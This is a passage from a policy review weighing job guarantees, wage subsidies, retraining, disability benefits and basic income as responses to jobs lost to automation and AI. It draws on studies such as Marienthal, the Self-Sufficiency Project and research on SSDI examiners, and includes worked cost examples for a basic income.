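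Jahoda, who studied Marienthal in the 1930s, later argued that a job provides time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose as well as pay. The review supports much of this. However, an Australian comparison found that money worries were the strongest influence on unemployed people's wellbeing and that social contact had no independent influence. Many people also keep working when they no longer need to. Between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in the American and Swedish studies kept working, even though the average prize in one American study was worth $7.2 million in today's money.

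The lottery winners already had jobs, and those with psychologically rewarding jobs were more likely to stay in them. Their choices are weaker evidence of whether an unemployed person would prefer a guaranteed job at the minimum wage to the same sum without a job.

Some of the review's evidence suggests that wellbeing does not come from work itself. When unemployed Germans reach retirement age, their satisfaction with life jumps, though their income and daily routine barely change. A wider European study found a 23% fall in depression once people pass the early retirement age. This seems to happen because society stops expecting them to have a job. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, but the 20–30% who feel they were forced out do much worse than those who chose to retire.

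Chan and colleagues stress choice. A job guarantee gives people the option of working, which a basic income does not, while a basic income makes it easier to choose not to work. Someone who has lost a job to a machine and wants another lacks the option of working. If most people were out of work, though, the stigma of unemployment might fade. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partners or neighbours are unemployed too.

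There is direct evidence that public jobs can do lasting good. During the Great Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on conservation projects. The review reports that taking part added about a year to their lives and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%, although their wages did not rise in the short run. A 58-year-old would have less to gain, with fewer working years left.

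### Alexander's objections to guaranteed jobs

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex is the fullest attack on guaranteed jobs from a supporter of basic income. He argues that guaranteed jobs would not help disabled people or people who already have too much to do. He estimates that 10–15% of jobless people are looking after a sick relative, and a guaranteed job would pay them only if they stopped providing that care. A single parent would need childcare before she could take a job. He expects governments to add free childcare at great expense, and so to pay extra to keep parents away from their children.

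The Austrian scheme partly solved this problem by offering part-time jobs to people with other obligations. India's old law promised work close to home and crèches at larger sites. Women did more than half of the work, but the crèches were often missing. In both schemes, carers still earned nothing for the hours they spent caring. The objection therefore holds for anyone who cares for a relative full-time, since a job guarantee would not help them as a basic income would.

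Alexander also argues that some workers do more harm than good. Suppose a competent person in a job produces one unit of value, but one worker in ten is so careless or disruptive that he destroys ten units. On average each hire loses the employer 0.1 units (0.9 gained and 1 lost) before any wage, so the employer won't fill the job even if people would work for almost nothing. Alexander expects the people who need guaranteed jobs to include more such workers than usual. Someone paid $10,000 to run a soup kitchen might not do $8,000 worth of useful work, and could cost far more than $10,000 if he burns the kitchen down.

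Marienthal shows that many long-term unemployed people can do useful work, including people with health problems and years without a job. But the social enterprise needed instructors, social workers and occupational physicians for fewer than fifty workers, and 32 of the 112 eligible people did not end up in a job, perhaps including some of those Alexander has in mind. India limited the damage from slow workers by generally paying for the amount of earth moved rather than for time, so that a slow worker earns less and costs less. This doesn't help with tasks that are hard to measure, such as caring for old people.

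Alexander also objects that a government that guarantees everyone a job cannot dismiss a worker who keeps setting fire to things. It must put up with him, invent a pointless task to keep him out of the way, or pay him to stay at home, which would amount to a basic income for only the worst-behaved workers. Neither scheme disproves this, because in Austria private employers could dismiss the workers they had hired with a subsidy, and the enterprise was too small and too well staffed to show what would happen nationally.

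A reader who works in Scandinavian social policy offers a partial answer in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Basic Jobs*. Scandinavian officials require people on social assistance to work if they can. When they test who can, they find that many long-term claimants are disabled and move them to a disability pension. On this account, the job guarantee doesn't have to employ everyone, but somebody must decide who is too ill to work, and Alexander wants to abolish that kind of gatekeeping.

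There is less support for his fear that public jobs would undercut private ones. He imagines the government using cheap labour to farm cows, bankrupting private farms and pushing down wages at McDonald's as their workers compete for jobs there. He concedes that good public jobs could have the opposite effect, and wage gains in India suggest that public jobs did so there. Readers' accounts of German jobs paying one euro an hour are closer to his prediction. One reader says that firms used them to replace properly paid staff, though another replies that the rules allow only work in the public interest that does not compete with business.

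Alexander has a better case about quality. He points out that a government short of money can easily let conditions in guaranteed jobs deteriorate, since the workers have nowhere else to go, whereas with a basic income "either citizens get their checks or they don't." Indian households' unmet requests for work and the new caps on central funding support him.

Alexander accepts that a job guarantee is cheaper than a basic income at the same level. One of his readers pointed out that people take a guaranteed job only if they have nothing better, so an unattractive job screens out those who do not need help. But the Austrian jobs did people good because their designers tried to make them attractive, and it is hard to design a job that does people good and also screens applicants this way. Simon Sarris, whose essay Alexander was attacking, answers that he never meant guaranteed jobs to suit everyone.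 He wants them as an option on top of existing benefits, which is close to what Austria offered.

### Sumner's wage subsidy

The economist Scott Sumner, replying to Alexander on Econlib, finds the case against guaranteed jobs very persuasive but still prefers to subsidise low wages. He would abolish the minimum wage. Suppose pay for entry-level work then settles at $9 an hour, and the government adds $6. More people want to work at the higher total, which pushes the employer's share down to about $8. The worker then gets $14, a gain of $5, and employers save the other $1.

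The subsidy shrinks by 50 cents for every extra dollar an employer pays, so a worker keeps only half of each raise. Someone whose employer pays $8 gets $6 on top, for a total of $14. Someone on $10 gets $5, for a total of $15, and someone on $12 gets $4, for a total of $16. Without the sliding scale, nobody would have a reason to take harder work for better pay.

Sumner thinks this would give workers much of the freedom that Alexander wants from a basic income. If employers are short of staff, a worker can leave a bad boss for a better one. A basic income set near the poverty line, he argues, would leave people struggling with the same rents and car repairs. He concedes that some people produce nothing an employer would pay for, that the subsidy would invite fraud, and that it probably couldn't cover the self-employed.

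The wage subsidy suits a hotel cleaner who lost her job because the minimum wage made her more expensive than a robot. If the hotel could pay her $20 a day, the same as the robot costs, and the state added $40, she would have a job again and earn $60 a day. She would also produce something worth $20 a day, which a person living on a basic income of $60 a day might not.

Canada tested a generous subsidy of this kind in the 1990s. The Self-Sufficiency Project offered single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year a supplement worth half the gap between their earnings and a target income. To qualify, they had to find a full-time job within a year, and they could then receive the supplement for up to three years. Researchers chose at random who got the offer. It roughly doubled full-time employment at its peak, but the effect faded. David Card and Dean Hyslop (2005), in *Estimating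 the Effects of a Time-Limited Earnings Subsidy for Welfare-Leavers*, found that the gains peaked after about 15 months and that the project had no lasting effect on wages. About half of the peak effect came from people hurrying to qualify before the deadline. Because working did not make people much more valuable to employers, a subsidy for displaced workers might have to be permanent.

### What retraining achieves

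Retraining has more popular support than any of these schemes, and its results vary more. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Kenneth Fortson, Dana Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of the main federal programmes in the United States, with about 36,000 people in 28 areas. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One got only basic information about vacancies, another also got individual help from staff, and the third could get money for training as well. After 30 months, individual help had raised earnings, but access to training money had not measurably raised them further.

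The trial was likely to understate the benefits of training. Many people in the other groups found courses and paid for them in other ways, so the groups differed less than intended. Thirty months is also a short follow-up, since someone who spends a year in class earns little that year. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations in *What Works?* and found that such programmes have almost no effect on average at first but show better results after two or three years, especially if they teach skills.

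Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) covers a longer period and workers more like those in the argument about automation. It examines Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that paid to retrain workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Workers who got this help differed in many ways from those who did not, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading.

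Each group of workers needed approval from a government investigator. Hyman used the fact that some investigators approved far more cases than others and that cases were assigned to them largely by chance. Suppose a strict investigator approves 50 of 100 workers and a lenient one approves 70 of 100 similar workers. If the lenient investigator's 100 workers later earn $1 million more in total, the 20 extra approvals must account for it, at an average of $50,000 each.

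His actual estimate, from records of about 300,000 workers, was also $50,000 over ten years. The gains came from higher pay and from more people staying in work, and he attributes the lasting part to training rather than the extra benefits. In the worst-hit regions, approved workers were more likely to change industry and move to places with better prospects. But the yearly gain shrank over time and had vanished by the tenth year, so retraining helped these workers through the worst period without giving them a permanent advantage. The estimate covers only workers whose claims investigators might have decided differently, so those with clear-cut claims could have gained more or less.

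Training for a particular industry has worked best. Providers choose a sector with good jobs, such as health care or information technology, work out with its employers which skills they need, and teach those. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-paid workers and found that earnings rose by roughly 10% to 40%. Earnings rose mainly because trainees moved into better-paid industries and occupations.

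Providers screen applicants for motivation and basic skills, and in one large trial, WorkAdvance, they accepted only about one in five. Researchers drew both the treatment and control groups from those who passed, so the gains are real for them, but the results do not show how the training would affect the applicants who were turned away.

### Older workers and people with little schooling

Older displaced workers usually gain less from training, largely because they have fewer years in which to benefit. In *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?*, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied displaced workers aged 35 and over in Washington State. They found that a year of community college raised later earnings by roughly 8% for men and 10% for women, about as much as for younger workers, but that older workers were much less likely to enrol.

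An 8% gain on a salary of $40,000 is $3,200 a year. A clerk who retires at 65 gains about $19,000 in total if he spends a year studying at 58, and about $115,000 if he does so at 28. If the older clerk could have worked that year, he would never make up the lost pay. If he could not have found a job anyway, the course costs him little, but he still needs someone to hire him afterwards.

A wage subsidy may suit him better. The trade programme offered some displaced workers aged 50 or over wage insurance, a measure Anthropic recommends. It paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024), compares people just above the age limit with people just below it. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers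 calculate that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. However, wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find any job.

People with little schooling have decades to benefit from retraining but often can't get onto the courses that work. A former warehouse picker who left school early may fail the entrance test for a course in medical technology. He could join the general federal programme, but its training funding produced no measurable gain.

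The closest evidence on workers leaving AI-exposed jobs is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman, Benjamin Lahey and colleagues. They examined 1.6 million spells of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023, comparing trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. People from exposed occupations gained from training, but about 25% less than people from less exposed ones. Those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general courses. The researchers judge that workers in 25–40% of occupations could raise their pay by moving to more AI-intensive work.

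Few of these people can have lost their jobs to AI, since nearly all the training took place before language models spread through offices. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one, because people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who do not. The most important finding for the argument about basic income is that the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers badly needed staff. If training helps mostly when vacancies are plentiful, it is least reliable when jobs are scarce and a country needs it most.

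In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre combined measures of exposure to AI with workers' savings, age, local job market and transferable skills to identify who would cope badly with losing their jobs. Most highly exposed workers, such as programmers and lawyers, were fairly well placed to find other work. About 6 million were not, most of them women in clerical and administrative jobs, such as insurance clerks and receptionists. The evidence on retraining is weakest for this group.

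### If the shortage of jobs lasted

Card, Kluve and Weber found that training and similar programmes are more likely to help in a recession, which seems to contradict the study of AI-exposed workers. The two findings may be compatible because people who train during a slump lose little by being in class and finish when employers are hiring again. If the shortage of jobs were permanent, hiring would not recover by the time they finished.

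Without a recovery, job seekers who get help largely take jobs that others would have got. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested this in France with job counselling for young graduates. They randomly varied the share of job seekers offered counselling in each area. Those who got it found stable jobs faster, but others in the same areas who did not get it did worse, especially where the labour market was weak. In the town with 900 jobs and 1,000 workers, the council could train all 100 unemployed people every year without reducing unemployment.

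A wage subsidy would work for longer, because it creates jobs by making people cheaper to hire. But its cost would rise as machines improved. If the price of renting a cleaning robot fell from $20 a day to $2, the hotel would pay the cleaner $2, and the state would have to add $58 to keep her on $60. The subsidy would then be almost a basic income, except that she would have to spend the day doing $2 worth of cleaning to get it. Sumner accepts something like this, since he says a basic income may make sense once robots do most of the work.

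Automation would affect a job guarantee less, because the government does not have to compete with machines. It could pay people to do work that others want a human to do, such as helping elderly residents or providing animal therapy for children, as participants did in Marienthal. This would also ease the problem that people without wages cannot afford to hire one another. But only about 1.5% of working-age people in Marienthal needed a guaranteed job. If 15% did, a municipality of the same size would have to find useful work for about 600 people instead of 60, as well as instructors and social workers to support them.

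A programme this large would be dangerous because so many people would depend on the state for their jobs. Chan and colleagues describe how the Gulf states employed most of their citizens in comfortable public jobs, and how some governments restricted civic life when people protested against subsidy cuts after oil prices fell. People who depend on the state for a basic income are exposed to the same danger.

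In studies of older volunteers, the benefits to health and mood appear at one or two hours a week, and more hours add little. If the same holds for younger people without jobs, a government could pay everyone a basic income and offer a few hours of organised work to those who wanted it, and they would get much of what Marienthal's carpenters and gardeners got from a full week. That would also weaken the case for requiring work in return for the money.

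## Natural experiments on disability benefits

Governments intend disability benefits for people who cannot work, but some of the money goes to people with a health problem who have lost the one job they could do despite it. Critics of a basic income say a better disability system would make it unnecessary, since the state could support those who cannot work without paying everyone who can. This would require officials to be able to tell who can work.

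Researchers cannot ethically deny disabled people benefits at random, so they rely on natural experiments. In these, something outside the applicants' control, such as a fall in the price of coal or being assigned a strict official, affects some people but not others much like them.

### How an American claim is decided

Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), funded mostly by payroll taxes, pays workers who become disabled. According to the Social Security Administration's *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, July 2026* (2026), 6.99 million disabled workers received an average of $1,635 a month. They also get public health insurance through Medicare, usually after two years. The benefit depends on past earnings, and applicants generally need to have worked for about five of the last ten years. Poor people without that record who are disabled or elderly can claim Supplemental Security Income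 (SSI), a guaranteed minimum income.

Both programmes use the same medical test. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations*, sets out its five steps:

1. **Current work.** Officials refuse anyone who earns more than a set amount, which was $1,620 a month for most people in 2025.
2. **Severity.** The impairment must significantly limit basic work activities, and doctors must expect it to last at least a year or to cause death.
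3. **Medical listings.** Applicants whose condition matches an official list of very severe impairments qualify whatever their age or schooling.
4. **Past work.** For everyone else, an examiner judges what the applicant can still do, such as how much she can lift. If she could still do a job she held in the past five years, she gets nothing.
5. **Other work.** The examiner then considers whether someone of her age, schooling and experience could move to a different kind of job that is reasonably common across the country. If she could, the claim fails.

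In 2022 the fifth step settled 47% of SSDI approvals and 36% of refusals.

French and Song (2012), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, quote a former deputy head of the agency on how it decides who is disabled. Someone who can manage only sedentary work counts as disabled if he is 55 or older, did not finish high school and has held only unskilled jobs. A similar young worker does not. So if two warehouse pickers have the same back injury, a 56-year-old may qualify when a 30-year-old does not, because the younger man has a better chance of finding other work. The test therefore already depends on the demand for labour as well as on health.

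The test of whether an applicant can do other work is crude. The work need not exist where the applicant lives, and no employer needs to have a vacancy or be willing to hire him. Examiners also look up jobs mainly in a government dictionary of occupations last updated in 1991. If AI eliminated most receptionist jobs, the dictionary would still list them as work that a picker with a bad back could do. The agency has committed more than $300 million to a replacement but has still not fully introduced it. By law, automation should make more people eligible, but with these tools that might take many years.

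Norway's system differs most from the American one for people who can do some work. Its disability benefit depends on how much earning capacity a person has permanently lost, and the loss usually has to be at least half, so someone who can still work half-time can combine wages with a partial benefit. American disability insurance pays nothing for partial disability.

### Claims follow lost jobs

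The share of American adults on SSDI rose by 60% between 1984 and 2001, while the nation's health was improving. Autor and Duggan (2003), in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*, attribute much of the rise to what they call conditional applicants, people with a health problem who keep working as long as they have a job but apply for benefits if they lose it. The more such people there are, the more claims a factory closure will produce.

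Autor and Duggan compared states whose industries were shrinking nationally with states whose industries were growing. Disability applications rose where demand for workers fell, and by the late 1990s a given loss of demand produced two to three times as many applications as before 1984. Congress loosened the medical rules that year, making it easier to qualify on grounds of pain or mental illness. They estimate that the changes together doubled the rate at which high-school dropouts who lost their jobs left the labour force, lowering the measured unemployment rate by half a percentage point.

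Benefits had also unintentionally become more attractive to low-paid workers. The formula adjusts past earnings for growth in the average wage, but wages at the bottom were falling behind the average. For a man in his late fifties at the tenth percentile of earnings, the benefit would have replaced 52% of his pay in 1979 and 74% in 1999. Automation that raised average pay and cut pay for menial work would widen the gap between them again, and lead more cleaners and pickers with bad backs to apply for disability benefits.

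Coal counties provide a cleaner test because the health of people in Kentucky does not affect the world price of coal. Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders (2002) studied the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. When local earnings fell by 10%, SSDI payments rose by 3% to 4%, and SSI payments by 4% to 7%. Lasting changes in earnings had a much stronger effect than temporary ones. This weakens the argument that disability insurance can cope with automation unchanged, because a worker whose trade has disappeared faces a lasting change. Disability payments also rose in towns that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports.

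Robots, by contrast, seem to have reduced applications for disability benefits. In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) used confidential records of SSDI applications from 2004 to 2016 to compare local areas whose industries were adopting robots at different rates. To separate the effect of robots from other local changes, they predicted each area's exposure from its industries in 1970 and the earlier spread of robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers cut applications by about 8 a year per 100,000 working-age residents. Nationally, that comes to about 35,000 fewer applications a year, or about 2% of the 1.6 million filed in 2022.

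The fall was largest among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rose in the same areas. One likely reason is that robots took over heavy and dangerous tasks, so fewer workers got hurt and more of those with bad backs could stay on. The finding depends heavily on car-making areas, which received most of the robots, so it may not apply to hotels or warehouses. Altindag and colleagues also point to a 2026 study by Di Giacomo and Lerch, in which some of the workers who left employment after robots arrived moved onto disability benefits. The two results are compatible, because robots can keep some people in work by doing the lifting but may push others onto benefits by taking over the whole job.

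Claims also fall when jobs improve. NBER's *Accounting for the Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment* (2026) reports that the share of working-age Americans on SSDI fell from a peak of about 4.2% around 2013 to 3.3% by 2024. The study it summarises, by Manasi Deshpande and three co-authors, attributes 57% of the fall in applications to better job opportunities for less-skilled men. Population ageing pushed applications up. The people who stopped applying tended to have moderate to severe conditions and a recent job. Many people with real impairments evidently kept working when they had a decent job.

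The newest figures are harder to interpret. Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026) report in *Social Security unraveling* that the agency lost 7,100 workers while claims were falling. Some of the latest drop may therefore reflect people who could not reach the office.

### Strict and lenient examiners

If most people on disability benefits could work, a stricter test would send them back to jobs, and the critics' case would be strong. Comparing successful applicants with refused ones cannot show whether most recipients could work, because refused applicants are healthier on average but also tend to have weaker work histories.

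Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, avoided this problem. In most state offices, a computer assigns each new claim to the next available examiner, regardless of its merits. Some examiners, like the investigators in Hyman's study of retraining, approve far more claims than others, so two people with the same condition can get different decisions by chance.

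Suppose two examiners in one office each receive 10,000 claims, and one approves 1,000 more than the other. Much of that difference disappears on appeal, and only about 243 more of the lenient examiner's applicants end up on benefits. Two years later, about 69 fewer of the lenient examiner's applicants are working than of the other's. If the benefits explain the whole difference in employment, they kept 69 out of 243 people, or 28%, from working.

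The main result comes from 2.2 million claims decided in 2005 and 2006, and concerns borderline applicants, whose outcome depended on the examiner. Maestas and colleagues estimate that 23% of applicants were borderline. Another 57% would eventually have received benefits whichever examiner they had, and 20% never would. The 23% estimate compares the strictest conceivable examiner with the most lenient. Without the most extreme 1% at each end, the borderline group shrinks to about 11%.

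The effect also varied widely, from nothing for the most severely impaired of the borderline applicants to 50 percentage points for the least impaired. On average, it shrank from 28 points after two years to 16 after four. Maestas and colleagues counted anyone who earned $1,000 in a year as working, which is a low threshold. Without benefits, the borderline group would have earned only a quarter to a half of what they had earned before applying.

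The share of refused applicants who work is larger than the 28-point gap, because some people on benefits work a little too. About 15% of all recipients earned more than $1,000 two years after the decision. If borderline recipients did the same, about 43% of them would have worked had they been refused, and most would still have had no job.

French and Song studied a later stage, when judges hear appeals. Hearing offices assign cases to judges in rotation, and some judges are much more generous than others. In 1.8 million cases from the 1990s, being awarded benefits reduced the share of applicants working three years later by 26 percentage points. In a simple comparison, 39.5% of refused applicants had earned more than $100 in the year, against 13.0% of successful ones. Deshpande, Gross and Su (2019) note in *Disability and Distress* that another study found a similar effect when a 1996 law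 ended benefits that people received because of addiction.

These numbers may understate how many refused applicants could work, because many are still trying to get benefits and cannot earn much while they appeal. More than 60% of those refused by a judge won benefits within ten years. French and Song estimated with a model that, without the chance to appeal, refusal would raise the share in work by 35 percentage points, and most people in their forties would return to work. This prediction is untested because nobody has abolished appeals. Even if it is right, many would remain without work, and French and Song found little response among applicants over 55. A stricter test would therefore be least likely to return people of that age to a job, including those whose occupations have disappeared.

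Being refused disability benefits does not always leave people destitute. Autor, Kostøl and colleagues (2019), in *Disability Benefits, Consumption Insurance, and Household Labor Supply*, followed Norwegian applicants whose appeals were randomly assigned to judges. Partners' earnings made up for much of what married applicants lost when refused, so the benefit was worth more to single people.

Getting the benefit may also harm some applicants. *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Mortality*, which uses the same assignment of judges, found that an award raised the chance of dying within ten years by 2.8 percentage points for borderline applicants but lowered it for sicker ones. Perhaps borderline applicants lose something by leaving work, as the Danish workers did when their plants closed.

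These studies also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the condition attached to it. An SSDI recipient who earns too much for too long loses the benefit. The OpenResearch participants got a similar sum each month with no such limit, and their employment fell by 4 percentage points, compared with 28 for SSDI recipients. The comparison is loose because the OpenResearch participants were younger and healthier, and their payments lasted only three years. The Finnish experiment is another reason for caution, since letting unemployed people keep their benefit after finding work did not bring them back to work in the first year.

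### Alexander's case for ending the sorting

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist, and some of his patients live on disability benefits. In his Slate Star Codex essay against guaranteed jobs, he describes three problems with the disability system and argues that a basic income would solve them all.

His first complaint is that applying is miserable. Clear cases take months, and people with chronic pain or mental illness may need several appeals. An official audit for 2006 supports him. It put the average wait at 131 days for a first decision and 811 days for a case that reached a judge, and applicants could earn very little while they waited. Maestas and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra month of waiting lowers later employment by about 0.4 percentage points. *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, a March 2026 report by advocates for disabled people, describes barriers to claiming.

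Alexander also says that disability has become a catch-all for people who cannot find work, which rewards those who exaggerate and punishes the honest. He is right about the catch-all, since conditional applicants are the people he describes, but they are mostly not faking. The examiner studies suggest that most borderline applicants would not work if refused, and the people who stopped applying when jobs improved had real impairments. A picker with a bad back can qualify without lying if he loses a job that had been arranged around his back.

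People without an impairment do have a reason to lie. A healthy 58-year-old insurance clerk whose occupation has disappeared fails at the second step, however hopeless her job search. If she stays out of work for about five years, she will usually lose her SSDI cover, so a later illness would not qualify her either. A graduate who never found a first job may never have had cover. The critics could fix some of this by counting only jobs that employers really offer. That would admit more pickers with bad backs, but the clerk would still need a diagnosis.

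The third complaint is that recipients must keep proving that they are disabled. Someone whose illness comes and goes may fear being seen in the park on a good day. One of Alexander's patients wanted to work ten hours a week but gave up the idea because he believed he would lose his payments. If he was on SSDI, this looks like a misunderstanding, since under the 2025 limit he could have earned up to about $37 an hour for those ten hours and kept his benefit. On SSI, he would have lost about 50 cents of benefits for each dollar he earned. But even if he misread the rules, fear of losing his payments kept him from a job he wanted.

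A basic income would end the sorting of applicants because nobody would have to prove that they qualify. The examiner studies strengthen this part of his case, since the outcome for a sizeable minority of applicants depends on which examiner handles their application.

He wrote in 2018 that disability had doubled in twenty years and was still rising, but the number of disabled workers on SSDI had peaked at nearly 8.95 million in 2014, according to *SSDI in Freefall* (Gelman, 2026). The July 2026 figure is 22% lower, and the age-adjusted share of men on the programme is at its lowest since 1984. The system is therefore not collapsing under a growing load of claims, contrary to what his 2018 essay implies. The reason for the fall helps his critics more than his supporters today, but it could later support his argument. If claims fell because less-skilled men had better jobs, they would probably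 rise again if machines took those jobs.

### What a flat payment leaves out

The strongest reply is that disabled workers could lose money. If a basic income of $1,000 a month replaced SSDI, the average disabled worker would lose $635 a month, or about $7,600 a year. The loss would be larger if the basic income had to be smaller because it was funded from existing benefit budgets. The worker might also lose Medicare, which for many disabled people is worth as much as the cash.

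The poorest disabled people, those on SSI, would do better with a basic income of $1,000 a month. The federal SSI payment is at most $994 a month in 2026 and shrinks as they earn, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Getting disability benefits got harder after the Social Security Administration changes* notes that they may not hold more than $2,000 in assets. A basic income would match that payment and let them save and work without losing it. But a flat payment would hurt disabled people who had paid into the insurance for decades.

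The same sum also buys less for someone who is disabled. Suppose two neighbours each live on $1,000 a month, and one of them uses a wheelchair and spends $300 on taxis and help with washing, which leaves her $700 for everything else. Equal payments would leave her worse off than her neighbour, and automation would not change this unless machines made care and transport much cheaper.

Supporters can answer that a basic income should come with a supplement for disabled people. Alexander's promise to end the sorting then no longer holds, because somebody has to decide who gets the supplement. But officials would have to judge only what help a person needs, not whether she could hold a job. Britain's Personal Independence Payment already works this way, and people can receive it whether or not they work. Claimants still have to fill in long forms and go through an assessment that many of them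 dread. With a basic income, those turned down would at least have something to live on while they appealed, and they could take a job in the meantime without weakening their claim.

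## Costings: whether a basic income is the simplest remedy

Supporters who call a basic income the simplest remedy may mean that it would be the easiest scheme to run, the cheapest, or the one that least distorts people's choices about work. A scheme can be simple in one of these senses but not the others. A payment to everyone, for instance, needs few officials but a lot of tax.

### Running the scheme

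A basic income is easy to run because officials don't have to decide who qualifies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is sceptical of the idea, but it accepts in *Basic Income as a Policy Option* (2017) that a universal payment would be simple and would leave nobody without support.

A basic income would save little on administration compared with what it would cost. The think tank Avenir Suisse (2024), which opposes a basic income, estimates that Switzerland spends 6 billion francs a year running its existing benefits, which pay out 77 billion. It estimates that a basic income of 2,650 francs a month would cost 248 billion a year. Saving the entire 6 billion would fund about nine days of payments, and some benefit offices would have to stay open to assess disabled people for extra help.

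A basic income would still need some administration. The state needs an accurate register of residents, because a payment to everyone who lives in a place gives others a reason to claim that they live there too. It also has to recover money from high earners, which requires records of what people earn, but the tax office already has these for most employees. A cleaner whose hours change every week would not have to report each change to a second office and wait for it to recalculate her benefit.

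### Ten adults and a $12,000 floor

The cost of a basic income depends on how one counts it. Suppose a town of ten adults wants everyone to have at least $12,000 a year and funds this with a flat tax on earnings. It can either top up the incomes of people below that floor, which is a guaranteed minimum income, or pay everyone $12,000, which is a basic income.

| | Nine adults earn $40,000 | Five adults earn $40,000 |
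|---|---|---|
| Total earnings | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a top-up | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Tax on earnings for a top-up | 3.3% | 30% |
| Cost of a basic income | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Tax on earnings for a basic income | 33.3% | 60% |
| What each earner loses under either scheme | $1,333 | $12,000 |

If nine out of ten adults are earners, a basic income of $12,000 each costs ten times as much as a $12,000 top-up for the tenth adult, but each person ends up with the same amount of money under either scheme. With the basic income, each earner pays $13,333 in tax and gets $12,000 back, a net loss of $1,333. With the top-up, each earner pays $1,333 in tax. The tenth adult receives $12,000 either way.

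The tax rates still matter, because they change what people gain by working more. If one of the nine can earn another $3,000 in overtime, she keeps $2,900 of it in the town with the top-up and $2,000 in the town with the basic income. The tenth adult, however, gains more from working under the basic income. If he is offered a part-time job at $9,000, the top-up shrinks by a dollar for every dollar he earns, so he has $12,000 whether he takes the job or not. With a basic income, and the tax still at a third, he would have $18,000 if he took it.

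An earner who quits work altogether would see her income fall from $38,667 to $12,000 under either scheme, so both give her the same incentive to keep working. The top-up discourages people who could earn only a little from earning more, while the basic income discourages everybody, though less strongly. The effect on people who could earn only a little matters most for the argument from automation, because a former warehouse picker's best offer may be a few hours of low-paid work.

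The town could even make the two schemes identical by reducing the top-up by a third of each dollar earned, so that it reaches zero at $36,000, and taxing earnings above $36,000 at a third. Each $40,000 earner then pays a third of her last $4,000, which is $1,333, and the part-timer has $18,000. This is a negative income tax. The town pays out $12,000 instead of $120,000, and everyone has the same income and reward for working as with the basic income.

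### Billions or trillions

Scott Sumner set out this equivalence on Econlib in 2019, in reply to an estimate by Scott Alexander. Alexander had multiplied 40 million poor Americans by $12,000 and halved the result to $240 billion a year, because most of them have some income and many live in families. He thought the government could raise about $200 billion of this by taxing the top 1% at 50% instead of 37%. Sumner replied that the honest figure counts the payment to everyone, which comes to trillions. For 330 million people, it is about $4 trillion a year.

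Neither figure is a good measure of the burden. Alexander's covers only the money needed to lift poor people to the poverty line, so it applies only to a top-up that shrinks by a dollar for each dollar earned. He wanted a gradual phase-out, which would also pay people well above the line and cost more. Sumner's figure includes money that the government would take back in taxes. A government that paid every adult $12,000 and taxed every adult $12,000 would have a vast budget but leave every adult's net income unchanged.

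Sumner worries about the tax on a person's next dollar of earnings, which is a better guide to the burden. He thinks high taxes are the main reason output per person in high-tax European countries is typically 20% to 40% below the American level. Europeans may also like long holidays, so taxes probably explain only part of the gap. One of his readers suggests taxing earnings at 50% up to $24,000, where the tax equals a $12,000 payment, and at 35% above that. This would hold down the rate for most workers by raising it for the lowest paid.

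### The Swiss proposal

Switzerland voted in June 2016 on a constitutional amendment that would have introduced a basic income. According to the Swiss government's page on the “Unconditional basic income” popular initiative, the text did not specify the amount or how it would be funded. Swissinfo's *A basic income for all* reports that the campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children, which would have cost 208 billion francs a year, or about 35% of GDP.

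The federal social insurance office, BSV, worked out where the money could come from.

| Source | Billion francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 francs a month from each worker's pay | 128 | 62% |
| Cash benefits that the basic income would replace | 55 | 26% |
| Spending cuts or new taxes | 25 | 12% |

A chart by BSV shows what this would have meant for individuals. Someone earning 6,000 francs a month would give up 2,500, receive 2,500 and still have 6,000. Someone earning 1,500 would give up all of it and receive 2,500. A housewife with neither pay nor benefits would also receive 2,500.

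For anyone earning less than 2,500 francs a month, the Swiss basic income would have worked like a top-up that shrinks by a franc for each franc earned. The person on 1,500 francs a month could have quit without losing any income, and the scheme would have lost 18,000 francs a year. If 100,000 people on that wage had quit, the gap of 25 billion francs would have grown by 1.8 billion.

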